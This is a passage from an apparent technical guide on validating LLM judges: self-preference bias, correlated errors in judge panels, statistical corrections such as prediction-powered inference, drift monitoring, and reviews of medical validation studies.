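In *Play Favorites*, the Llama and Mistral judges didn't favour related models, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, especially on whether they stuck to the source text. Pombal and colleagues found something similar on HealthBench, where Llama 4 Maverick was 29 percent less likely to wrongly mark a failed criterion as met when the answer was its own than when it came from an unrelated model. The two Claude judges showed no self-preference on that benchmark either.

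Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies often mistook confusion for bias. They reproduced four earlier experiments and examined the questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative. They replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it has no preference for its own answer. This control accounted for about 90 percent of the self-preference on average, and 44 percent of the experiments showed no self-preference or a preference against the judge's own answers.

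In *Beyond the Surface*, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model had a self-preference of 41.7 points, the largest in a test of different model sizes. But Roytburg and colleagues found that it chose its own inferior answers 49.8 percent of the time and other models' equally poor answers just as often, so its choices were nearly random. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answers 50 percent of the time. If those answers deserved to win only 8 percent of the time, the judge would appear to have a self-preference of 42 points.

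Some preference remained after this control. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 points. The results vary so much between models and tasks that an evaluator has to measure the preference of the judge being used rather than rely on an estimate from another study.

### When judges of several families prefer the chatbot

For *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, Hao, Holmes and colleagues (2026) collected 157 questions that prostate cancer patients had sent to the Mayo Clinic. Each question had a reply from the clinic's staff and another from a chatbot based on GPT-4. Three clinicians graded all 314 replies without knowing who had written them. They rated the staff's replies higher on completeness, correctness and clarity, and the chatbot's higher only on empathy. They were also more likely to judge a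 chatbot reply unusable or in need of major editing.

LLM judges with the same rubric preferred the chatbot on all four qualities. The scores below are averages out of 20.

| Judge | Chatbot's replies | Staff's replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | 1.93 |

The paper suggests that the GPT-4 judge recognised and favoured its own kind of text, but the results for that judge are unclear. The paper reports in its text that GPT-4 preferred the chatbot, yet the staff did better in the printed averages. The other three judges seem to prefer machine-written text in general, rather than text from a related model. GPT-4o is related to the chatbot but favoured it no more than Gemini and Llama did.

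Length can't explain it, since the two sets of replies averaged 135 and 132 words. The judges may have favoured the chatbot's polished writing, or lacked the clinicians' knowledge of caring for such patients. An audit at a German hospital, covered in a later section, also found a preference for machine-written text.

This preference matters a great deal if the clinic wants to know whether a chatbot writes better replies than its staff. If the clinic had compared only chatbots, the preference might have affected them all equally and done little harm.

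### Using a judge from another family

The usual remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the models it grades, which is sensible if such a judge is available and grades well. The study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis used Gemini, Qwen and Kimi to judge replies from GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. However, a comparison that includes all the major model families may leave no unrelated judge to use.

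Models from different families can also behave alike. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly nine models responded to a few test prompts. Some Qwen and GPT models were as similar to each other as models from the same family usually are.

An unrelated model may also be bad at the task. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 72B exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that experts recommended a wrong answer. Qwen alone was right 66.5 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 82.8 percent when GPT-4o reviewed Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer, but fell to 50 percent when Kimi K2.5 was the reviewer, even though Kimi alone had been right 82 percent of the time. The models were answering exam questions rather than grading, but the results are a reason to test each new judge against experts, even if it's unrelated to the model it grades.

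### Judge panels

A panel of judges from different families reduces the effect of each judge's preference for its own family. Suppose a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini judge each overrate their own family by 6 points. The panel's average then overrates each of these families by 2 points, which cancels out in comparisons between them. But a Qwen model would be at a 2-point disadvantage because no judge on the panel is from its family. The biases also cancel out only if they are equal, and Ansari and colleagues found a ninefold range in bias across judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-family panel reduced self-preference in a test of instruction-following but didn't eliminate it.

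Panels are also supposed to correct individual mistakes by majority vote. As with experts, this works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6 percent of the time. Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.39. One way this can happen is that all the judges give the same verdict on 39 percent of the items and err independently on the rest. On the shared items, the panel is only as good as one judge, so its accuracy is

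0.39 × 80% + 0.61 × 89.6% = 85.9%.

| Judges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 85.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92.2% |

Correlated errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. If nine judges erred independently, about one in 260,000 of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong, but with the correlation it's about one in six.

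The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who tested nine judges from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference was the majority of 100 human labels per item. To find how many independent votes the panel is worth, Kohli divides the number of judges by the design effect, the same correction as for several criteria from one answer:

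9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous verdicts were wrong.

Judges from different model families still tended to make the same errors. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within a family, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Some of the shared errors may reflect doubtful human labels, but even on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. The panel was as accurate as its best member on one dataset and 2.5 and 6.5 points worse on the other two.

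The psychosis study had a similar result. Its panel of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, compared with 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. If the judges had made independent errors and the labels had been evenly split, the panel's kappa would have been about 0.85. The judges also agreed with each other more than independent errors would explain. The kappa between Gemini and Qwen was 0.70, whereas independent errors would have given about 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.51.

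The sample was too small for the difference between 0.74 and 0.75 to be meaningful, because the 448 judgments covered only 64 replies to 16 messages. A panel can be a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge is best, but identifying the best judge requires human labels. In the psychosis study, those labels came from two people without clinical training, so the study doesn't show how well the panel or Gemini would match clinicians.

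Agreement between judges from different model families can't replace experts, because the judges may agree on the same mistakes. A panel of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama would have unanimously preferred the Mayo Clinic's chatbot on correctness, but the clinicians would have disagreed. The LLM judges of human-rights cases in the first section also agreed with one another far more than with the students.

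### Outputs from every family in the calibration set

The calibration set needs outputs from every family that the judge will score. In the worked example, an evaluator who calibrated only on outputs from the judge's own family would find the judge 8 points too generous. The judge gives the other family an average of 62 and the experts give it 60, so subtracting 8 points from every score would lower the judge's average to 54 and increase its error from 2 points to 6.

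If the evaluation compares models with doctors or lawyers, the validation set also needs human-written text. The evaluator should report the gap between the judge's scores and the experts' scores separately for each model family, with a confidence interval. If the labels are yes or no, the evaluator should instead report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each family. When a new family is added, experts have to label some of its outputs before its scores can count.

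This can be expensive. With five model families, 100 summaries from each and ten minutes per summary, one physician would need about 83 hours. An evaluator who can't afford that could compare fewer families, starting with those the hospital or law firm might buy.

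## Using the scores: correcting for judge error and checking again

Validation shows how often a judge is wrong, but it doesn't remove the errors from the judge's scores. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of the answers that experts would pass (its sensitivity) and fails 70 percent of those they would fail (its specificity). If experts would pass 70 percent of a system's answers, the judge passes

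0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.72.

The reported 72 percent is almost right, because the good answers that the judge fails (7 in 100) nearly cancel out the bad ones it passes (9 in 100). But if experts would pass only 30 percent, the same judge passes

0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.48.

When the true pass rate is 30 percent, the judge wrongly fails 3 answers in 100 and wrongly passes 21, so it reports a pass rate of 48 percent and a poor system looks mediocre. This judge's errors cancel out only when the true pass rate is 75 percent. Grading more answers with the same judge doesn't remove the bias. With 1,000 answers, the usual 95 percent interval runs from 45 to 51 percent, still far from the true 30.

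### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity *s* and specificity *c* can work backwards from the judge's pass rate *p* to the true pass rate θ:

θ = (*p* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

In the second example, the formula gives (0.48 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.18/0.60 = 0.30. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* takes this formula from a 1978 method for correcting disease rates measured with imperfect tests.

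In practice, *s* and *c* are themselves estimates from the calibration set, so the interval has to allow for errors in them too:

θ ± 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of calibration answers that experts marked as fail and pass, respectively. The paper's full version adds a few invented successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more accurate in small samples.

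Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers and experts label another 200 chosen at random, passing 60 and failing 140. The corrected pass rate is 30 percent, plus or minus 11 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 200 expert labels, and even an unlimited number of judge grades would only reduce the margin to about 10 points. In the paper's simulations of a similar judge, with the same numbers of answers and labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95 percent of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except when the true rate was near the point where the judge's errors cancel out.

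The corrected estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the judge altogether. On their own, the 200 expert labels give an estimate of 30 percent, plus or minus 6 points. According to the paper, if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can grade unlimited answers, it must be right more than about 85 percent of the time to be worth including. A judge that is right 90 percent of the time helps only if the true pass rate is between about 17 and 83 percent. If the true pass rate is 95 percent, the judge must be right about 96 percent of the time.

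### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels, because it also uses the experts' own pass rate. It has four steps:

1. The judge grades every answer.
2. Experts grade a random part of the answers without seeing the judge's grades.
3. On that part, the evaluator subtracts the experts' pass rate from the judge's.
4. The evaluator subtracts this difference from the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers.

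In the example, the judge passes 480 (48 percent) of the 1,000 answers that experts didn't see. Of the 200 that both graded, the judge passes 96 (48 percent) and the experts pass 60 (30 percent). The difference is 18 points, so the corrected pass rate is 48 − 18 = 30 percent. The same steps work for average scores on a scale. The answers that experts grade have to be chosen at random, because the difference would be misleading if they graded only the answers that looked doubtful.

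A refined version adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

corrected rate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the remaining answers − judge's rate on the experts' part).

Setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's grades, and setting λ = 1 gives the basic version of the formula. The best λ is higher when the judge's grades follow the experts' more closely. The evaluator estimates it from the labelled answers, and here it is about 0.42.

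| Method | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores without correction | 48% | ±3.1 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 30% | ±10.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 30% | ±7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.42 | 30% | ±5.5 points |
| The 200 expert labels alone | 30% | ±6.4 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds beyond the example. In large samples, the basic version is more precise than the correction by sensitivity and specificity. For yes-or-no labels, the version with the best λ is as precise as any method can be with these data.

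Unlike prediction-powered inference, the older correction still works when the pass rate changes. Suppose the experts' labels come from an earlier batch of answers with a true pass rate of 50 percent. The judge would have passed 60 percent of that batch, a difference of 10 points. Subtracting 10 from the judge's 48 percent gives 38, which is 8 points too high. The formula with sensitivity and specificity still gives 30, so it is the better choice when the calibration set is old or has extra faulty answers. Prediction-powered inference is better when experts can label a random part of the answers being scored.

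The older correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity (*s*) and specificity (*c*) haven't changed, but they can differ between systems. Fiedler simulated two systems for which *s* + *c* − 1 was 0.3 and 0.6. Applying one set of error rates to both made the comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. Fiedler recommends reporting *s* + *c* − 1 for each system with its interval. The correction divides by this number, so it is useless when the number might be zero. For one judge's grades of a model's biology answers, the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25.

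These methods don't change individual verdicts. They help a hospital estimate what share of its discharge summaries are sound, but they don't help if the hospital uses the judge to decide which summaries to file.

### How many expert ratings a judge can replace

Kim turns the same idea into a way to plan a study. The evaluator first decides how many expert ratings, *n**, would give enough precision without a judge. If the judge grades *N* answers in total and its ratings have a squared correlation of ρ² with the experts', the number of expert ratings *n* has to satisfy

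1/*n** = (1/*N*) × [1 + (*N*/*n* − 1)(1 − ρ²)],

which gives

*n* = *N*(1 − ρ²) / (*N*/*n** − ρ²).

In Kim's example, the evaluator wants the precision of 200 expert ratings, ρ² is 0.7 and the judge grades 2,000 answers. The experts have to rate 2,000 × 0.3 / (10 − 0.7), or about 65, of those answers. With 100 expert ratings, about 400 judge ratings are enough. The number of expert ratings needed can't fall below *n**(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many answers the judge grades.

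A squared correlation of 0.7 means a correlation of 0.84, which is higher than many judges reach. The German law exam judge had a squared correlation of only 0.58 on solutions written by people. At a squared correlation of 0.4, the experts would have to rate 125 answers instead of 65.

The evaluator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot, and Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot may overestimate it. If the evaluator plans for 0.7 and the true value is 0.5, the 65 expert ratings give only as much precision as about 126 would without the judge. Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low value. The formula also treats the expert ratings as correct, so it doesn't account for disagreement between experts.

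If the judge is more accurate on some kinds of question, experts should rate more answers of the kinds where it is less accurate. In another of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 answers of one kind with a ρ² of 0.8 and 500 of another with 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 expert ratings takes 33 expert ratings of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both kinds at the same rate would take about 101. The saving is modest and never exceeded 13 percent in Kim's comparisons.

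### False findings at high agreement

When two systems are equally good, a significance test at the usual 5 percent level should find a difference only 5 percent of the time. Arawjo simulated such tests on uncorrected scores from a biased judge. For scores on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as quadratically weighted kappa, and their rate returned to 5 percent only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the tests still gave a false positive about 37 percent of the time.

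A judge can make random errors, which affect both systems alike, and it can also have a bias that favours one of them, perhaps because that system writes longer answers. Random errors lower agreement a lot, but they also make any difference between the systems harder to detect. A small bias creates a false difference while barely lowering agreement. As random errors shrink, agreement rises, but the test also becomes more likely to detect that false difference.

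Suppose two equally good systems each write 500 answers, the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge scores one system's answers 0.2 points too high.

| Random error (standard deviation) | Correlation with experts | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.71 | 61% |
| 0.3 points | 0.95 | 86% |

Grading more answers makes this worse. With 2,000 answers per system, even the judge with the larger random error would give a false positive 99 percent of the time.

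With yes-or-no labels, a judge that makes few errors can't have a large bias, so a higher kappa helps. But at a kappa of 0.81 on evenly split labels, the judge is still wrong on almost 10 percent of the answers. If these errors favour one system by 5 percentage points, and each system has 500 answers and a pass rate near 50 percent, the test finds a false difference about 35 percent of the time.

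Arawjo also shows the effect with real data. Six LLM judges scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics, and their average had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human scores on a random sample. The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but the trained raters' scores for all the essays did not (p = 0.47). The judges' main error was overrating one topic by 0.15 points. After prediction-powered correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of labels and got a false positive 5 percent of the time.

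He concludes that researchers should correct the scores however high the agreement is. His other advice concerns when a judge is worth using:

- The squared correlation between judge and humans should be at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. The human labels are then worth about 1.5 times as many. Below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing.
- Each system or condition should have at least 30 human labels.

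These thresholds apply only if the labelled items are a random sample and were not used to build the judge. If the systems answer the same questions, people must label every system's answer to each sampled question. The judge must also grade many more items than people do, since the figure of 1.5 assumes 1,000 graded items. With 30 labels and 300 judge grades per system, a judge at the 0.4 threshold adds the equivalent of only 17 labels.

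The minimum of 30 labels is enough for the correction to work properly, but not for a precise result. Even if those 30 labels give as precise an estimate as 47 would, the interval around a pass rate of 50 percent is still about ±14 points.

### When the judge is no better than the model it grades

A judge is most useful for grading new models, but these may be better at the task than the judge is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that in this case a judge can at most double the value of the expert labels, however many answers it grades. The proof makes four assumptions:

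- The experts' labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes or no.
- The experts label a random sample. The judge grades those answers and any number of others drawn independently from the same population.
- The correction is right on average, and it uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the model's true pass rate.

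The last assumption is the paper's definition of a judge that is no better than the model. It suits tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. Under these assumptions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Using the judge's scores can make a set of expert labels worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many, so at most twice as many.

Kim's example, in which 65 expert ratings are as informative as 200, is therefore impossible for yes-or-no grades of such a model. Arawjo's threshold of 0.4 can still be met. The judge in Legal Research Bench agreed with attorneys on about 87 percent of whole answers. For any model that truly passes at least 87 percent of the questions, that judge could at most double the value of the attorneys' labels. This limit will apply to more models as they improve.

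If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion. For example, if the model passes 60 percent of the questions and the judge agrees with experts on 90 percent, the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, and the limit is a factor of eight. The actual gain is usually much smaller. If this judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, each expert label is worth about 2.7 labels used without the judge.

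High agreement doesn't guarantee a gain. If a model's true pass rate is 95 percent, a judge that passed 95 percent of the model's answers at random would produce the correct pass rate and agree with experts about 90 percent of the time, but its verdicts would add no information.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible gain on a multiple-choice test and on MT-Bench. It stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give a probability instead of a yes or no raised the gain somewhat. A similar limit of two holds for judges that give probabilities under prediction-powered inference, though Dorner and colleagues don't prove it for every other method.

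The limit can be exceeded when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has the correct diagnosis or a detailed rubric. Drawing separate samples from different kinds of question may also help a little. But a hospital or law firm testing a very strong model should expect to save at most half of its expert labels.

### Changes that require a new check

A corrected score becomes outdated when the labels used to correct it do. Several kinds of change can invalidate the judge's validation, and some are much easier to check for than others.

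**A new judge version.** *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma became stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones, so most of the change cancelled out in its average score. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each one.

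Zhang and Yang propose having a new version of the judge grade a fixed set of items of known quality before it replaces the old one. This takes about 200 calls to the model. The right response depends on what has changed.

| Change in the scores | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All scores moved up or down | The average changes but the order doesn't | Adjust the new scores using the fixed set |
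| Items changed places | The order differs more than when one version grades twice | Grade everything again or keep the old version |
| Scores bunched together | More than half the items get the same score, or good and bad items score almost alike | Don't use the new version |

They set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, so other evaluators should treat them as a starting point. A small fixed set can also understate a change in strictness. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 fixed items, but by 0.73 on the larger pool.

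A new prompt can change a judge's scores even when the model stays the same. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of the new Mistral version's scores but didn't affect the spread of the old version's. In another test, a model scored summaries again after being told to be stricter, and its old and new scores for overall quality matched only 26 percent of the time.

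Evaluators can check a new version of the judge, or a new prompt, by running it on the held-out items that experts have already labelled. This requires no new expert ratings, but it works only if the evaluators didn't use those items to choose the prompt.

When a judge starts grading a new system, experts have to label some of that system's answers, as with a new model family. They also have to do this for a new version of a system the judge already grades if the new version's answers are longer or its mistakes are harder to spot.

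**A new specialty.** One judge that Fiedler tested had an *s* + *c* − 1 of 0.64 on a model's maths answers but only 0.18 on the same model's biology answers. The new Mistral version hardly distinguished between research proposals but could still tell good code reviews from bad ones. A judge therefore needs a new validation when it moves from cardiology to oncology, or from contract law to criminal law. This is the most expensive change because it requires different experts and often a different rubric.

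A judge's agreement with experts can also fall when nobody has changed anything on purpose. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and points out that a change in the cases alone can cause it. For instance, a clinic might start seeing more complicated patients.

### Detecting drift with a running sample

Experts can detect drift by continuing to label a small random sample of new outputs. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service in which people label about 300 machine-written explanations a week. The sample covers each of the judge's possible decisions and favours newer items, where drift is most likely. The service compares the judge and each rater with the same majority label, and reviews the judge if its agreement with that label falls outside the raters' usual range. The judge stayed within that range in every weekly sample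 during a large test. But the range widens when the raters disagree more, so a fixed minimum level of agreement would also be useful in medicine or law.

Few hospitals could afford 300 expert labels a week, but a smaller sample can still detect a large change. Suppose experts label 50 outputs a week and normally disagree with the judge on 10 percent of them, and the hospital investigates any week in which they disagree on 10 or more. If the true disagreement rate doubles to 20 percent, the hospital has a 56 percent chance of noticing in the first week and a 91 percent chance of noticing within three weeks.

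Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Even if nothing changes, this rule has a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm each week, and a 72 percent chance of at least one over a year. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that a common method, which repeats a significance test after every new observation, gave a false alarm in 75 percent of the simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a bet that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1 and tends to grow only if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels has shifted. An alarm goes off when the stake reaches a set level. If the gap hasn't shifted, the chance of ever getting an alarm is at most 10 percent, however often someone checks.

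Li also addresses the problem that a falling score may mean either a worse system or a stricter judge. The judge regrades a fixed set of old outputs with human labels, called anchors, at regular intervals. Since the outputs and labels don't change, any lasting shift in the anchors' scores must come from the judge. Li tested this on a real change of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by only 2 to 7 percent of the scale. With 200 anchors and one regraded for every five new outputs, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one regraded for every 20 new outputs, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each type of output.

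Once labeled, anchors need no further expert time, and they can include many faulty outputs. This makes them useful for checking whether the judge still catches rare errors, which a small weekly sample would seldom contain. But anchors can't show that the judge does poorly on a new kind of case, so evaluators also need expert labels on a fresh random sample. They can use these labels to correct that period's scores as well.

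The anchors' labels can go out of date. If a new clinical guideline changes a recommended dose or a new statute changes a limitation period, a judge that follows the old rule will still match the old labels. Experts then have to relabel the affected anchors, and the evaluator has to update the rubric before testing the judge again.

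## What the medical validation studies established

Two reviews from 2026 describe how researchers have checked LLM judges in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers the 49 studies mentioned earlier. Thirteen of them used no human experts, and the rest used a median of three. In 36 studies, the researchers ran no test for bias. Three studies checked whether the order of the answers mattered, two checked whether the judge favoured its own outputs, and none checked whether the judge's scores stayed stable over time.

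The missing bias tests are more worrying than the small panels, because three careful experts can provide a usable majority label, but even a large panel won't reveal a bias unless someone tests for it.

The MedJUDGE review proposes requirements that rise with clinical risk. A judge used only in research should be validated by experts from one site. A judge whose scores feed directly into patient care should be validated by experts from several institutions, with a replication and continuous monitoring. At every level, scores should vary by less than 5 percent when the order of answers or the grading scale changes, and their correlation with answer length should be below 0.2. The review presents these limits as starting points because no clinical data support them yet.

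A larger review, by Li and colleagues, covers 134 studies, but its median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts comes from only ten of them, with kappas ranging from 0.59 to 0.88. These results show that good agreement is possible on several medical tasks, but they don't reliably predict agreement on a new one. The ten tasks range from checking the quality of medical images to grading clinical risk on four levels, and kappa depends on the number and balance of the labels. Researchers whose judge agreed poorly with experts may also have changed it before publishing.

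The review's median leaves out a poor result from one of the studies. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. The review's range starts at 0.59, so it must have included only the 0.78.

### Agreement with physicians who often disagree

The benchmarks HealthBench and MedHELM have some of the largest expert panels, with 262 physicians and 49 clinicians. In both, an LLM judge or panel agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. The MedJUDGE review gives these figures:

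| Benchmark | Statistic | LLM with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro-F1 | 0.572 to 0.706 | 0.569 to 0.730 |
| MedHELM | Intraclass correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The physicians' agreement with each other is low, so these standards are easy to meet. A judge that labelled HealthBench criteria at random, with the same proportion met as in the physicians' labels, would have a macro-F1 of 0.50. In MedHELM, if the clinicians' errors were independent, a judge that always gave the true score would have an intraclass correlation of about 0.60 with a single clinician. The panel's 0.47 is well below that. Without confidence intervals, it is also not enough to conclude that the panel is better than a clinician.

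### Strict and lenient judges on the same labels

Judges with similar overall agreement can make opposite kinds of error. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested five candidate judges for an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The candidates graded 6,853 criteria in the HealthBench format, which physicians had already labelled. The table covers the criteria on which the physicians agreed, 85.2 percent of which they marked as met. The last two columns are calculated from the others. The factor shows how much a judge shrinks the gap between two systems.

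| Judge | Agreement | Met criteria it marks as met | Unmet criteria it marks as unmet | Kappa | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.32 | 0.52 |

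Llama and Nemotron are lenient and would pass about half of the faults. GPT-5 is strict and finds most of the faults, but it also rejects 30 percent of the criteria that physicians marked as met. Its agreement with the physicians is lower than that of a judge that marks every criterion as met. Some of its extra rejections may be correct, since physicians can miss gaps, but we can't tell from these labels.

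The best judge depends on the use. Someone choosing by kappa would pick Nemotron, which misses 45 percent of the faults. GPT-5 would be better for finding faults for a clinician to check. Ren picked gpt-oss-120b, mainly because its overall share of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians', about 73 percent against their 77, which is a reasonable basis for reporting scores without correction. But on the criteria in the table, gpt-oss-120b marks about 76 percent as met, compared with the physicians' 85 percent, so its overall match depends partly on criteria that the physicians disputed.

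### Summaries of patient records

*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge that scores a summary in 22 seconds. Seven physicians had scored 200 summaries of patients' earlier visits on nine attributes. The researchers used 160 for development and tested the judges on the other 40, comparing the median of the physicians' scores with the median of seven runs of each judge. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples, had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians (95 percent interval 0.772 to 0.854).

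That interval is probably too narrow. By the earlier sample-size formula, 40 independent summaries would give an interval of about ±0.10. The published interval is less than half as wide, seemingly because the calculation counted several scores from the same summary as independent. The figure is also the highest among many models and prompts, which makes it slightly optimistic.

The judge's scores also tended to differ from the physicians' in one direction. The median difference was zero, but the middle half of the differences ranged from 0 to 1 point, and a test for a shift was statistically significant (p < 0.001). On a five-point scale, one point could separate an acceptable summary from a poor one.

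On a second task, summarising patients' active problems, the same judge's intraclass correlation was lower, at 0.710 on 31 summaries. The result is still useful because the records came from a different hospital and the researchers did not train the judge further.

Croxford and colleagues also tried panels in which LLMs discussed each summary. The best panel did worse than o3-mini alone (0.768). In one case, two agents both gave a summary 5 for organisation, and the panel accepted that grade. The physicians' median score was 3, the same score o3-mini had given alone.

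### Chatbots and suicide risk

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validated the judge for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. LLMs played the users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Six clinicians rated the conversations, three to each, on five questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

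The three clinicians agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (0.71 to 0.82), and GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed with their consensus at 0.81 (0.75 to 0.87). It is fairer to compare GPT-4o with individual clinicians. Adding it as a fourth rater lowered alpha only from 0.77 to 0.76, which implies an alpha of about 0.75 between GPT-4o and individual clinicians. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the clinicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other.

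For a safety test, the missed harms matter more. By consensus, the clinicians found high potential for harm in 106 of the 450 ratings. The four LLM judges caught between 82 and 90 of these, missing 15 to 23 percent.

GPT-4o was especially lenient on the question of whether the chatbot respected the limits of an AI. The clinicians gave the worst rating on this question 37 times out of 270 (14%), usually because the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental illness. GPT-4o gave it 3 times out of 90 (3%).

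The users were simulated, and the clinicians found their communication style only "somewhat realistic". The clinicians and some of the paper's authors worked for Spring Health, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Patients' questions about surgery

The strongest favourable result comes from *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026), which studied 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and an assistant that answers questions about preparing for and recovering from surgery. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four classes, based on whether the question was within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant responded properly. They then settled their disagreements, sometimes with a third physician.

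The judge's classification matched the physicians' in 93.1 percent of exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852 (0.823 to 0.882). The counts below combine the four classes into correct and incorrect responses.

| | Physicians: correct | Physicians: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 878 | 35 |
| Judge: incorrect | 50 | 322 |

The judge flagged 90.2 percent of the incorrect responses and accepted 94.6 percent of the correct ones. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so it estimated that 71.1 percent of the responses were correct, compared with the physicians' 72.2 percent.

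The study tested the judge on a held-out set, because the researchers adjusted the prompt on 132 simulated questions and then left it unchanged for the patients' questions. The sample is large and the counts are public. The main statistical weakness is that each patient contributed about 11 exchanges on average. If the judge's errors on one patient's exchanges had a correlation of 0.2, the interval around kappa would be about ±0.05 instead of ±0.03, which would still be a good result.

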